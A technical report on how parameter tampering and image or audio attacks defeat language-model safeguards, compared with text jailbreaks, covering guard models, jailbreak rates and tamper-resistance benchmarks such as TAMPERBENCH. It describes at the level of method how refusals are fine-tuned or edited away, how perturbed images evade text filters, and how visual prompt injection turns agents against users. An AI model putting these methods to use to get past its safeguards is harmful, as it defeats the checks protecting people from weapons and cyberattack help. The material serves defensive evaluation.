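# Parameter tampering and multi-modal attacks on deployed language models: how they differ from prompt jailbreaks and how well defences hold

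## What protects a deployed language model, and what the two kinds of attack change

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies deploy these models as chatbots, coding assistants, and agents that carry out tasks with little supervision, such as filling in forms or working through a website. A capable model could also help someone make a weapon or break into a network, so developers add safeguards that stop it from answering certain requests.

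The most familiar way to get around those safeguards is a prompt-level jailbreak, which is text that gets an unmodified model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Parameter tampering weakens a model's safeguards by changing the numbers that make up the model. A multi-modal attack doesn't change those numbers and arrives wholly or partly through an image, a sound or a video. How well each attack works depends largely on where the safeguards are, because some exist only in the model's numbers and others are separate programs that a provider runs alongside it.

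### How a model processes words, pictures and sound

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that allow it to process inputs and generate outputs (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A large model has billions of them. Training sets their values, which then stay fixed until somebody changes them.

Software first splits a user's question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which combines them with its own weights and mixes in information from the other tokens. The intermediate results are called activations. The model uses the last set of activations to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Activations exist only while the model processes a particular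 input, whereas the weights are the same for every user and conversation. Changing the weights therefore affects all later conversations, while a cleverly worded prompt affects the conversation it appears in.

To process pictures or sound, a model also needs an encoder, a neural network with its own weights that turns pixels or sound waves into vectors. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026), a survey of published attacks, describes the process in three steps. Each input $X_i$ goes through its own encoder, which gives $Z_i = E_i(X_i)$. A fusion step combines the results into one representation, $Z = f(Z_1, \ldots, Z_n)$. The output is then $Y = g(Z)$, where $g$ is the part of the model that generates the answer. Fusion can simply place the image vectors in the same sequence as the word vectors, or it can let one kind of input guide how the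 model processes another. Either way, a question in a photograph can reach $g$ just as a typed question can, though it goes through a different encoder first.

### Safeguards inside the weights

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes a typical course of training in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge quantity of internet text of mixed quality. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller set of good answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from those comparisons to score new ones. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model's weights to favour answers that score well. More broadly, fine-tuning is any further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, and both developers and outsiders can do it.

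Developers can build in protection at two points in this process. The first is before pretraining, when they can filter out documents that teach dangerous skills so that the model never acquires them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) takes this approach for models whose weights anyone can download, and also combines it with a technique that disrupts harmful activations. *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update on technical safeguards (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), reports signs that filtering works better against complex abilities, such as helping with weapons development, than against simple ones, such as producing offensive text. Developers also can't be sure they have caught every harmful document in such a large collection. And some knowledge that would help attackers, such as how to write good code, is too useful to honest users to leave out.

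Refusal training comes later and uses examples and ratings of the model's answers to teach it to decline harmful requests. It leaves in place the knowledge needed to answer them. According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), by Claude's developer Anthropic, Claude learns in training to decline to help with harmful illegal activities and to recognise attempts to produce malicious code or fraudulent content. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to resist them, which is called adversarial training. The resulting tendency to refuse is spread through the weights, and the model file contains no list of forbidden topics that somebody could read and check.

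A model can have knowledge without the refusals that normally limit its use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models mentions a "helpful-only" version from training that has no safeguards. Developers make such versions to measure what a model can do without restrictions. Someone who strips the refusals from a finished model is trying to get much the same kind of model.

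### Safeguards around the weights

A guard model is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs for harmful content. Llama Guard, for example, classifies both user messages and chatbot replies. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes it as a control that does not rely on the chatbot's own refusals.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company builds a safety classifier. Staff write rules that separate allowed content from restricted content, produce training examples from the rules, and train a small classifier on them. When the classifier detects a restricted request, the system hands it to a less capable model. The classifier can stop a harmless question or miss a harmful one, and the company chooses which error it would rather make. At launch, the classifier blocked almost all biology questions. In August 2026, the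 company changed the boundary between allowed and restricted content, which in its own tests cut biology-related hand-overs by about 85%.

A guard model's input matters as much as how well it classifies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends filters that can handle common encodings, take the earlier conversation into account, and process text extracted from images and other non-text inputs. It also recommends activation monitors, which are small classifiers that are trained on the model's internal states and can raise an alarm before the harmful part of an answer appears. Although these monitors use the model's internal states, they are still extra programs, and whoever runs the model decides whether to switch them on.

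Account monitoring looks for misuse that no single exchange reveals. In 2025, Anthropic described summarising individual interactions so that staff can spot such misuse, as well as issuing warnings and closing accounts. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable class of models, partly to find attacks that run across many requests.

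The same company's product range shows that the outer layers are separate from the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are one underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity; organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. The system card for the previous version states that the two have identical weights, so a customer who moves from one to the other gets the same weights with different software around them.

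That arrangement works because Claude is a hosted model, which stays on its provider's computers and is available to customers only through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Its developer can publish a guard model to go with it but cannot make anybody use it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says people can use, alter and pass on such models "without limitations". A downloaded copy comes with the effects of data filtering and refusal training, which are built into the weights, but not with guard models or account monitoring.

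### One refusal and three ways past it

For example, a publisher might run a chatbot for readers of its detective novels, using a model whose training text included all of the latest book. The publisher doesn't want the chatbot to spoil the ending, so refusal training has taught the model to decline requests for it, a guard model checks each typed question and each answer for spoilers, and staff look into accounts that keep trying. If a reader types "Who did it?", the model replies that it can't give away the ending.

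In a prompt-level jailbreak, the reader rewords the question until the model no longer treats it as a request for the ending. The refusal training is still in place but fails to apply. The new wording must also get past the guard model's check on the question, and the check on the answer may still catch the murderer's name before it reaches the reader.

If the publisher has released the weights, the reader can download them, train the copy a little further until it stops declining, and ask "Who did it?" in plain words. This is parameter tampering, and it removes the refusal for every later question to that copy. The guard model and the account checks no longer apply either, because they aren't part of the downloaded file. If the reader had instead changed a hosted model through a fine-tuning service, the refusal would have weakened in the same way, but the publisher's guard model and staff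 would still be in place.

A multi-modal attack does not require changing the weights. The attacker writes the question on a sheet of paper and uploads a photograph of it with a few neutral words. The guard model's check on typed text finds nothing to block. The image encoder still passes the question to the model, which may well answer if its refusal training consisted mostly of typed requests. The only remaining protections are the check on the answer and the staff who watch the account.

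Leaving the final chapter out of the training text would have helped in all three cases, because even a model that no longer refuses can't reveal who the murderer is if it never learned that. A tamperer who already had the book could still train their copy of the model on the missing chapter.

### The routes by which weights change

Definitions of tampering vary slightly. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing how well models withstand tampering, includes changes to a model's activations as well as to its weights. Parameter tampering is narrower and covers only the weights. *TAMPERBENCH* also counts a model as successfully tampered with only if it answers more unsafe requests and largely keeps its general abilities, since a model that agrees to everything but can no longer do anything well is much less dangerous.

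The weights can change by five routes:

- In harmful fine-tuning, somebody trains the model on examples of compliance with harmful requests, either on a downloaded copy or through a provider's fine-tuning service.
- In harmless fine-tuning with side effects, a developer adapts the model to an ordinary task and wears down its refusals without meaning to.
- In direct editing, somebody rewrites particular weights so that the model stops refusing, with no retraining, which practitioners call refusal removal or abliteration.
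- With altered files, somebody changes the stored weights before the model starts, or publishes a doctored model for others to download and build on.
- With memory faults, a disturbance in the computer's memory flips some of the bits that hold the weights while the model is running, and the file on disk stays intact.

These routes require different kinds of access. Anyone can fine-tune or edit an open-weight model on their own hardware. Customers of a hosted model can change its weights only as far as the provider's fine-tuning service allows, and an attacker who wants to alter the files or the memory must first gain access to the provider's machines or its supply chain. Harmless fine-tuning requires no attacker, so an organisation that has customised a model for its own staff may be running a tampered one without knowing it.

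### The forms of multi-modal attack

An adversarial perturbation is a small computed change to an image or recording, often imperceptible to people, that alters the model's output. Text drawn in an image carries a request past filters that check only what the user types. A split request divides its meaning between an image and text so that neither looks harmful alone. Visual prompt injection places instructions in an image or on a screen, where an AI agent encounters them during a task and follows them.

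Jain and colleagues write the altered input as $X + \delta$ and count the perturbation $\delta$ as small if $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$, meaning that its size, on a chosen measure, stays within a fixed limit. One common measure limits how much any single pixel may change, which permits tiny changes all over the image. Another limits how many pixels may change, which permits a few large changes. Testing a defence under one measure and limit does not establish that it holds under others. Drawn sentences and split requests have no such limit, because they need not be hidden from people.

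Visual prompt injection also differs from a jailbreak in that it targets the user. The person who sends a jailbreak, with or without pictures, wants the forbidden answer. The victim of an injection has asked for something ordinary, and a third party who controls a web page or document turns the agent against them. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, and compares it with the decades-old flaw that lets attackers insert database commands through a web form.

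Of the 65 works for which Jain and colleagues tabulate full details, 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve audio, so defenders of voice assistants have far less research to draw on. Eleven of the 65 concern attacks on training, which can combine parameter tampering with multi-modal input. In such a combined attack, the attacker plants a hidden response in the weights, and an ordinary-looking picture later triggers it. Inspecting the picture alone may reveal nothing wrong, because the fault is in the model.

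## Why changed weights and non-text inputs are harder to defend than text prompts

The resistance of the best hosted models to text jailbreaks is a baseline for judging tampering and multi-modal attacks. That resistance has improved a great deal since 2025, but no developer has yet made a model that resists every text jailbreak.

### How well hosted models resist text

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's hosted models on 7,826 harmful requests. A separate model reworded each request to get it past the target's safeguards. An attempt counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. Across the two kinds of attack used against all three models, 5.76% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5, and 8.19% against its successor,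 Fable 5.1.

Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play templates, rarely worked. In about 47,000 attempts against each of the two older models, they succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8 and 17 times against Fable 5. Automated search, in which the attacking model reads each reply and tries again, did best against all three models. A single persuasive rewording succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5 but 7.63% of the time against Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of that gap. In both rounds, the attacker was an open-weight model that had been tampered with to remove its refusals, which would otherwise have interfered with the test.

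Those rates cover every kind of harmful request, but developers protect some subjects much more heavily than others. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the time needed to jailbreak a model at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 tracked universal jailbreaks, single techniques that unlock most or all harmful tasks in a field. The technology news site UKTN (2025) reported that the time testers needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours, but that every system remained vulnerable. The Decoder reported that in 2026 AISI took six hours to find one for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

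Fable 5 resisted jailbreaks for longer. Before its launch, Anthropic offered rewards for jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 with nearly the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5. About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours, produced no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on a particular task. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or go back a step after being blocked. An automated attacker that could go back completed 5% of its tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. AISI's testers got Fable 5 to answer individual questions about cyberattacks within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a long one.

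A dispute in June 2026 showed how hard it is to agree on what counts as breaking a safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way to prompt the model into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. The US government learned of this and placed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its launch, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. The company then found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but stops more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

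*Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, said that the model's restriction on cyberattacks had failed within days. Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that Anthropic rejected a separate claim by an outside researcher, saying that some of the researcher's examples hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information.

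Part of the disagreement comes from how Anthropic sets its classifiers. It deliberately has them block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so a prompt can get past a block without obtaining anything dangerous. Anthropic put all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June in this minor category. AISI's early results make that hard to accept in full, because its testers obtained answers about exploiting vulnerabilities as well as finding them, and Anthropic had classed exploit development as high-risk when it listed what the classifiers should block.

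Published defences for text have also done much worse under attack than their designers reported. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences, most of which had been reported to hold attackers' success rates near zero. They included added instructions, training on known attacks, separate filters and hidden test signals. Adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They beat three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. The attackers had plenty of computing time and could see the filters' confidence scores, which a provider can keep secret, so these rates don't carry over directly to a hosted product. But they show that a good score against a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence of robustness.

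### What an attacker gains by holding the weights

Let $F(X;\theta)$ be the output of a model with weights $\theta$ for an input $X$. A jailbreaker looks for an $X$ that produces a harmful answer while $\theta$ stays fixed, so the defender needs safe outputs for every $X$ the attacker might find. A tamperer can also replace $\theta$ with new weights $\theta'$. This makes the requirement much stronger, because the defender needs safe outputs for every $X$ and every $\theta'$ that the attacker can reach with the data and computing time available.

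Guard models, which don't come with a copy of the weights, provide much of the protection. Anthropic tested this on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 gained the ability to run arbitrary code in more than half of the 41 test environments. The safeguards for Fable 5, which has the same weights, flagged 407 of 410 runs. Davies reported that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The lack of outer safeguards could account for much of that gap, though some developers of open models may also have put less work into refusal training.

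A model's own refusals can be strong. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a policy paper by Gomes (2026), cites research showing that a very small amount of further training can undo a model's refusals at little cost. Unlike a jailbreaker, who has to find wording that the refusal training failed to cover, a tamperer can train directly against the refusals and measure progress at each step.

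Gomes objects that this weakness isn't peculiar to open weights, because the same research undid a hosted model's refusals through its provider's fine-tuning service. The objection is fair, since the danger comes from being able to change the weights, and restricting downloads removes only one way to do that. Still, a provider that offers fine-tuning can inspect the training examples, test the result and keep its guard models running. It can do none of this when the model runs on somebody else's computer.

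Nobody monitors a local copy, either, so an attacker can fail thousands of times on it and approach a hosted service only when an attack is ready, if at all. On its hosted service, by contrast, OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher-risk.

Finally, a developer can't repair copies of a model that other people hold. After the Amazon report, Anthropic changed its classifier for every user of Fable 5 at once. Such updates slow attackers even when they don't stop them. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, needed five days to make a jailbreak built for an earlier version of the safeguards work on the launch version. A developer that has released its weights can publish a safer version, but anyone can keep using the old one.

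The harm from a failed safeguard also depends on what the model can do. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, so a tamperer usually gets a weaker model than someone who fully jailbreaks the best hosted one. This protection is temporary, and the gap is shrinking. It was six to ten months through most of 2025. Filtering the training data can also limit what a tamperer gains. AISI tested this in open-weight protein models and found it effective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

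### Why pictures and sound are easier to search

Images and sound are harder to defend against than text because they can be changed in very small steps. Text consists of separate tokens, but an attacker can slightly raise or lower the brightness of each pixel in an image, or each of the many numbers that make up a recording.

Gradients are easier to use against images than text because pixel values can be changed in small steps. A gradient estimates how much, and in which direction, a small change to each number in the input would alter the model's output. One calculation covers every pixel, and the attacker repeats it after each small change to move the output towards the answer they want. With text, the gradient can point to a vector that matches no word, so the attacker must use a nearby token, which may have a quite different effect. Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on text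 "still unreliable" and note that small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably.

Counting the possible inputs gives a sense of the difference in size. A colour image 336 pixels wide and 336 high has

$$336 \times 336 \times 3 = 338{,}688$$

values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue level. If each value can move by up to 8 levels either way, it has 17 possible settings, which gives

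$$17^{338{,}688} \approx 10^{416{,}700}$$

variants of a single picture. Most of them would look the same to a person. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allows $100{,}000^{20} = 10^{100}$ combinations.

This comparison explains little, because both spaces are far too large for an attacker to search exhaustively or for a defender to check. Nobody could try even $10^{100}$ strings. The more important difference is how much the attacker learns from each attempt. In an image, the gradient shows how to combine hundreds of thousands of tiny effects. Suppose that moving one value by one level raised the model's score for a forbidden answer by only 0.00001. Moving all 338,688 values by 8 levels, each in the helpful direction, would raise the score by about 27. Real models don't respond so evenly, so a search proceeds in small steps, but the example shows how an invisible change can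 have a large effect. By contrast, one well-known gradient method for text needs about 256,000 queries to the model to adjust 20 tokens.

The history of the two fields supports this explanation. According to Nasr and colleagues, simple algorithms that need little computation break defences for image classifiers far more reliably than people can, while the reverse is true for text. On a selected set of defended systems, their automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants in a human competition with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded in all of them. Strong attacks on text therefore still require human ingenuity, whereas an attacker with access to an image model's gradients can automate most of the work.

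The main limit on this argument is that computing gradients requires access to the weights. Jain and colleagues explain that attackers without the weights must send many queries or prepare an image on another model and hope that it also works on the target. Many perturbed images fail on closed models. An attacker who can change the weights of an open model has little need of a perturbed image. Gradient search matters most when an organisation offers a chatbot built on a public model. Outsiders can't change the organisation's copy, but they can download the same model and prepare images against it in private. A private model that uses a public image encoder has a smaller version of the same problem, since encoders can inherit weaknesses from the models they come from.

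### Filters and refusals that cover only text

A filter for typed text can miss a photographed question, but providers can fix this by checking images too. OpenAI uses a monitor that checks the text and images going into its image generator and the pictures coming out. However, a monitor that reads images is also a neural network that processes pixels, so small computed changes may fool it as well. Nasr and colleagues point out that attackers in earlier image research fooled a classifier and its detector at the same time.

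Refusal training on typed requests leaves a similar gap. It teaches the model to refuse certain patterns of word vectors, but an image encoder may turn the same request into a different pattern. That pattern may carry enough information for the model to answer the request without triggering a refusal.

Adding vision can also weaken refusals that already worked for text. Developers built many early vision-language models by attaching an image encoder to a finished text model and training the two together on questions about pictures. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong et al., 2024) found that this extra training could undo the text model's safety training, and that the training data itself contained harmful material. This multi-modal weakness therefore came from a change to the weights, made by fine-tuning that was not meant to weaken safety. The paper also found that adding examples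 of safe behaviour with images, either during the visual training or afterwards, restored the refusals with little loss of usefulness.

Large developers now test for this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on forbidden requests that combine text and images, in which Astra's responses were generally safer than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The 2024 result therefore does not describe today's leading hosted models well, but anyone who attaches an encoder to a downloaded text model may still repeat the same mistake. OpenAI's image tests use fixed requests, so good results are only weak evidence that a model would resist an attacker who adjusts an image after each refusal.

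### Where text remains the easier route

Attacks that are harder to defend against aren't always more likely to happen. A text jailbreak requires no graphics card or training data, and anyone can copy one from a public forum. Fine-tuning a large model takes suitable hardware and some skill, and causing a memory fault requires access to the same physical machine as the victim. For most people who want one forbidden answer from a hosted chatbot, rewording the question is the obvious thing to try.

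Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks rates a technique on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it needs, and how easily others can find it. The scale can also describe attacks that change a model's weights or use non-text inputs. Removing a model's refusals works on many tasks and lasts as long as somebody keeps the altered copy, but the attacker gains only what that model can do. A perturbed image may take a lot of preparation and work on only one model. A text jailbreak often works on only a few tasks, but once it is public, reusing it takes almost no effort.

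An organisation should therefore start from how it deploys its model. Text jailbreaks are possible in every form of deployment in the table below, so the two middle columns show which other attacks each form allows.

| Form of deployment | Ways the weights can change | Attacks through images, sound or screens | What the defender still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone can fine-tune the model, remove its refusals or pass on a doctored copy | Anyone can use gradients to prepare an input, though tampering usually makes this unnecessary | Only the contents of the weights before release |
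| Fine-tuning service | Customers can submit harmful examples, or weaken refusals by accident with harmless ones | The same as for hosted chat, if the model accepts images or sound | Training data, tests of the tuned model, guard models, accounts |
| Hosted chat with images | An attacker needs to break into the provider's systems or supply chain | Text drawn in images, split requests and perturbed images; gradient search is also possible if the model or its encoder is public | Guard models on inputs and outputs, account monitoring, updates |
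| Screen-reading agent | The same as for hosted chat, or for open weights if the agent runs on the user's own computer | Third parties can place instructions on pages and in documents | The agent's permissions and the user's approval of risky actions, plus guard models |
| Shared GPU (a graphics processor that several customers use) | Another customer may be able to cause memory faults; altered files are also a risk | Depends on the inputs the model accepts | Separation between customers, memory protection, checks on the weights |

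## Testing whether safeguards survive changes to the weights

An organisation that releases a model's weights, or lets customers fine-tune a hosted model, needs to know how changes to the weights affect the model's safeguards. Testers have to tamper with copies of the model and measure the results, because asking the unmodified model harmful questions can't show these effects.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) summarises research from 2023 showing that tampering can remove or weaken a model's safeguards. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, for less than $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues removed safeguards with only about 100 training examples, and Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data weakened them.

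These experiments showed that removing safeguards took few resources, but each team chose its own data, settings and scoring, so nobody could tell whether one model resisted tampering better than another. Hossain and colleagues published *TAMPERBENCH* in February 2026 to allow such comparisons. They tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of attack, and most of their procedure would suit a developer testing a single model.

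### Choosing the attacker and the attacks

A claim that a safeguard survives changes to the weights means little unless it specifies which changes the attacker can make and how much data and computing power they have. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) compares the problem to certifying safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and it does not cover other tools or longer attempts.

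In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the attacker has the weights and a budget of about 1,000 training steps, each of which updates the weights using a small batch of examples. The budget affects the outcome. In a side experiment on one Llama model, increasing the number of harmful training examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best harmfulness score from about 0.63 to about 0.70, on a scale from 0 to 1.

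The tester then measures the untouched model, since a bad score after tampering may reflect safeguards that were weak from the start. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.90 after tampering, among the highest scores in the study, but it had already scored 0.64 before.

The next step is to apply several kinds of tampering, because a safeguard that survives one may fail against another. Six of the nine attacks are malicious fine-tuning, and they differ in how many weights they update and what they train the model to do. Three of these six, known as jailbreak-tuning, train the model to comply when a request uses a particular kind of wording. Two more fine-tune the model on harmless text. The last leaves the weights alone and alters the vectors that represent the prompt inside the model.

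None of the nine edits weights directly, so the results don't cover refusal removal, which is a common gap. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete measure, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal states with far fewer resources. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that simpler methods raised success rates against protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

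Fine-tuning also has many settings, and an attack with poorly chosen ones can fail even against a weak safeguard. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, or 21 × 8 × 40 = 6,720 trials in total. Software chose each new combination of settings based on the earlier results. They ran the attack on prompt vectors with only one set of settings, because each run used seven to eight times as many computing resources. This attack had comparatively mild effects on the larger models, but a search over settings might have found stronger ones.

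### Scoring harmful answers

Software can easily check whether a model refuses, but an answer without a refusal may still be useless. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, describe a jailbreak that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and reportedly worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. When they tried to reproduce this result, most of the answers were vacuous or incoherent.

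Their scoring method, StrongREJECT, has a second language model judge whether an answer is a refusal, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - r) \times \frac{s + c}{2}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The grader rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and rescaling these ratings to run from 0 to 1 gives $s$ and $c$. A refusal always scores 0. An answer with a 4 for specificity and a 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. The full benchmark has 313 questions in six categories of forbidden content. An average of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that a model answered 80% of the questions, as an attack success rate would.

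Souly and colleagues compared StrongREJECT's scores with five paid raters' scores for 1,361 answers. StrongREJECT's scores were on average 0.012 higher than the human ones, whereas a simple search for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.484. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also found that StrongREJECT did well on two sets of answers, and that the choice of grader could change a study's conclusions.

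The grader is less accurate on answers that people judge at least partly harmful, which make up most of a tampered model's output. Its typical error was 0.196 on these answers, compared with 0.077 across all answers. Under the grading instructions reproduced in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the grader must also give the higher rating when in doubt.

Hossain and colleagues scored their results with two versions of StrongREJECT. The first uses a general-purpose model as the grader, and the second uses a small model trained to imitate such grades. After malicious tampering, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 with the first grader and 0.76 with the second. The main patterns were the same with both, so comparisons between models are more trustworthy than any single score.

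A high StrongREJECT score also doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour, so that publishing the answers would do no harm. The benchmark measures whether a model is willing to answer and can do so coherently. A developer who worries about weapons needs separate tests of whether a tampered copy could help someone build them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that developers of open-weight models were running such tests comprehensively. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only known case of a leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a pre-release test with adversarial fine-tuning.

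### Measuring what the tampered model can still do

Some attacks damage the model along with its safeguards. Hossain and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 14 subjects and ten options per question. When they chose the attack settings purely for harmfulness, the score of one model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 59% to 18%, where guessing would get about 10%. Even a detailed, confident-sounding answer from a model in that state would probably be wrong.

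They therefore discarded every trial in which the MMLU-Pro score fell by more than 10% of its original value, and used the most harmful remaining trial as the result. A tampered copy of Qwen3-8B had to score at least 53%.

The limit is rough. The team used 560 MMLU-Pro questions, and on a sample that size, a model that truly gets 59% right will often score two points higher or lower by chance. MMLU-Pro is also a stand-in for other abilities. When scores on it fell by 10% or more, scores on tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions fell as much in 79–89% of cases. Scores on a test of biology research skills moved independently of MMLU-Pro, so a developer concerned about biological misuse should measure biology directly.

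The timing of measurements matters too. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, point out that a model that stays safe for 400 steps resists tampering better than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. They measure safety $S(t)$ and ability $C(t)$ every 100 steps during the attack and combine them as

$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

which they call the tamper resistance integral. Because the two are multiplied at each point, a model that is safe only because it no longer works gets a low score. Some of their models recovered temporarily during the attack, which a single measurement at the end would miss. They used only 100 questions per benchmark, however, so small differences between models in their ranking mean little.

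### Results for 21 open-weight models

Hossain and colleagues report both the worst score across all attacks and the average across the malicious ones. An attacker needs only one attack that works, so the worst score is a better guide to whether a safeguard can fail. The average gives some idea of how long an attacker would have to search.

For every model, including the five with added defences, at least one attack pushed the harmfulness score above 0.74 while keeping ability within the limit. Among undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the worst-case score was between 0.86 and 0.90 and the average between 0.82 and 0.85. The most effective attack, a form of jailbreak-tuning, averaged 0.84 across all the models. Plain harmful fine-tuning of all the weights averaged 0.82, so an attacker gained little from the more elaborate method.

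Harmless fine-tuning also weakened safeguards, with little loss of ability. After training on passages from books, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 for harmfulness, compared with 0.85 under malicious attacks. The 0.35 probably overstates the effect of ordinary fine-tuning, because the researchers also searched for the most harmful settings in this test, whereas most developers choose settings that suit their task. Still, an organisation that fine-tunes a model should test the new version rather than rely on results for the original.

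Qwen models with refusal training held up better against malicious tampering than Qwen base models, which have had only pretraining, but Llama models with refusal training held up worse than Llama base models. The table gives average harmfulness after tampering, as scored by the smaller grader.

| Model | Base version | Version with further training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
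| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The Llama result seems to come mostly from the quality of the answers. After tampering, both 8B versions refused about 10% of the time, but the one with further training gave slightly more specific and convincing answers. The base models often continued the question instead of answering it. Training a model to be a helpful chatbot apparently makes a tampered copy more helpful too. Qwen3-4B refused more often than its base version (15% against 9%) and gave slightly worse answers when it complied. Details of Qwen's safety training aren't public, so the cause of the difference is unknown.

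A model can also appear resistant because it is less capable. The smallest Qwen base model averaged 0.76 with the first grader and the 8B base model averaged 0.84, yet they refused at nearly the same rate. The smaller model scored lower because it wrote worse answers.

In a limited check, two larger models were no more resistant to tampering than smaller ones. Under harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8B models in the same families. The check used 30 trials per attack and only one or two attacks per model. The study didn't include any of the leading open-weight models, which are now much larger than 70 billion parameters.

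### How tests make safeguards look stronger than they are

Qi and colleagues repeated the published tests of two defences, RepNoise and TAR, which are meant to stop fine-tuning from restoring harmful answers or knowledge. Both defences had looked durable in their developers' own tests, but they failed when Qi and colleagues made small changes to those tests.

One such change was the order of the training examples. TAR's developers had tried to restore a defended model's score on WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. They reported that two of three attacks left the model near the 25% expected from guessing on the biology section, while the third reached about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, shuffling the examples each time. The best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the score of the original, undefended model. The developers'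 figures fell within the range of the new runs, so they hadn't misreported anything, but their results depended partly on chance, and an attacker can repeat an attack until it succeeds.

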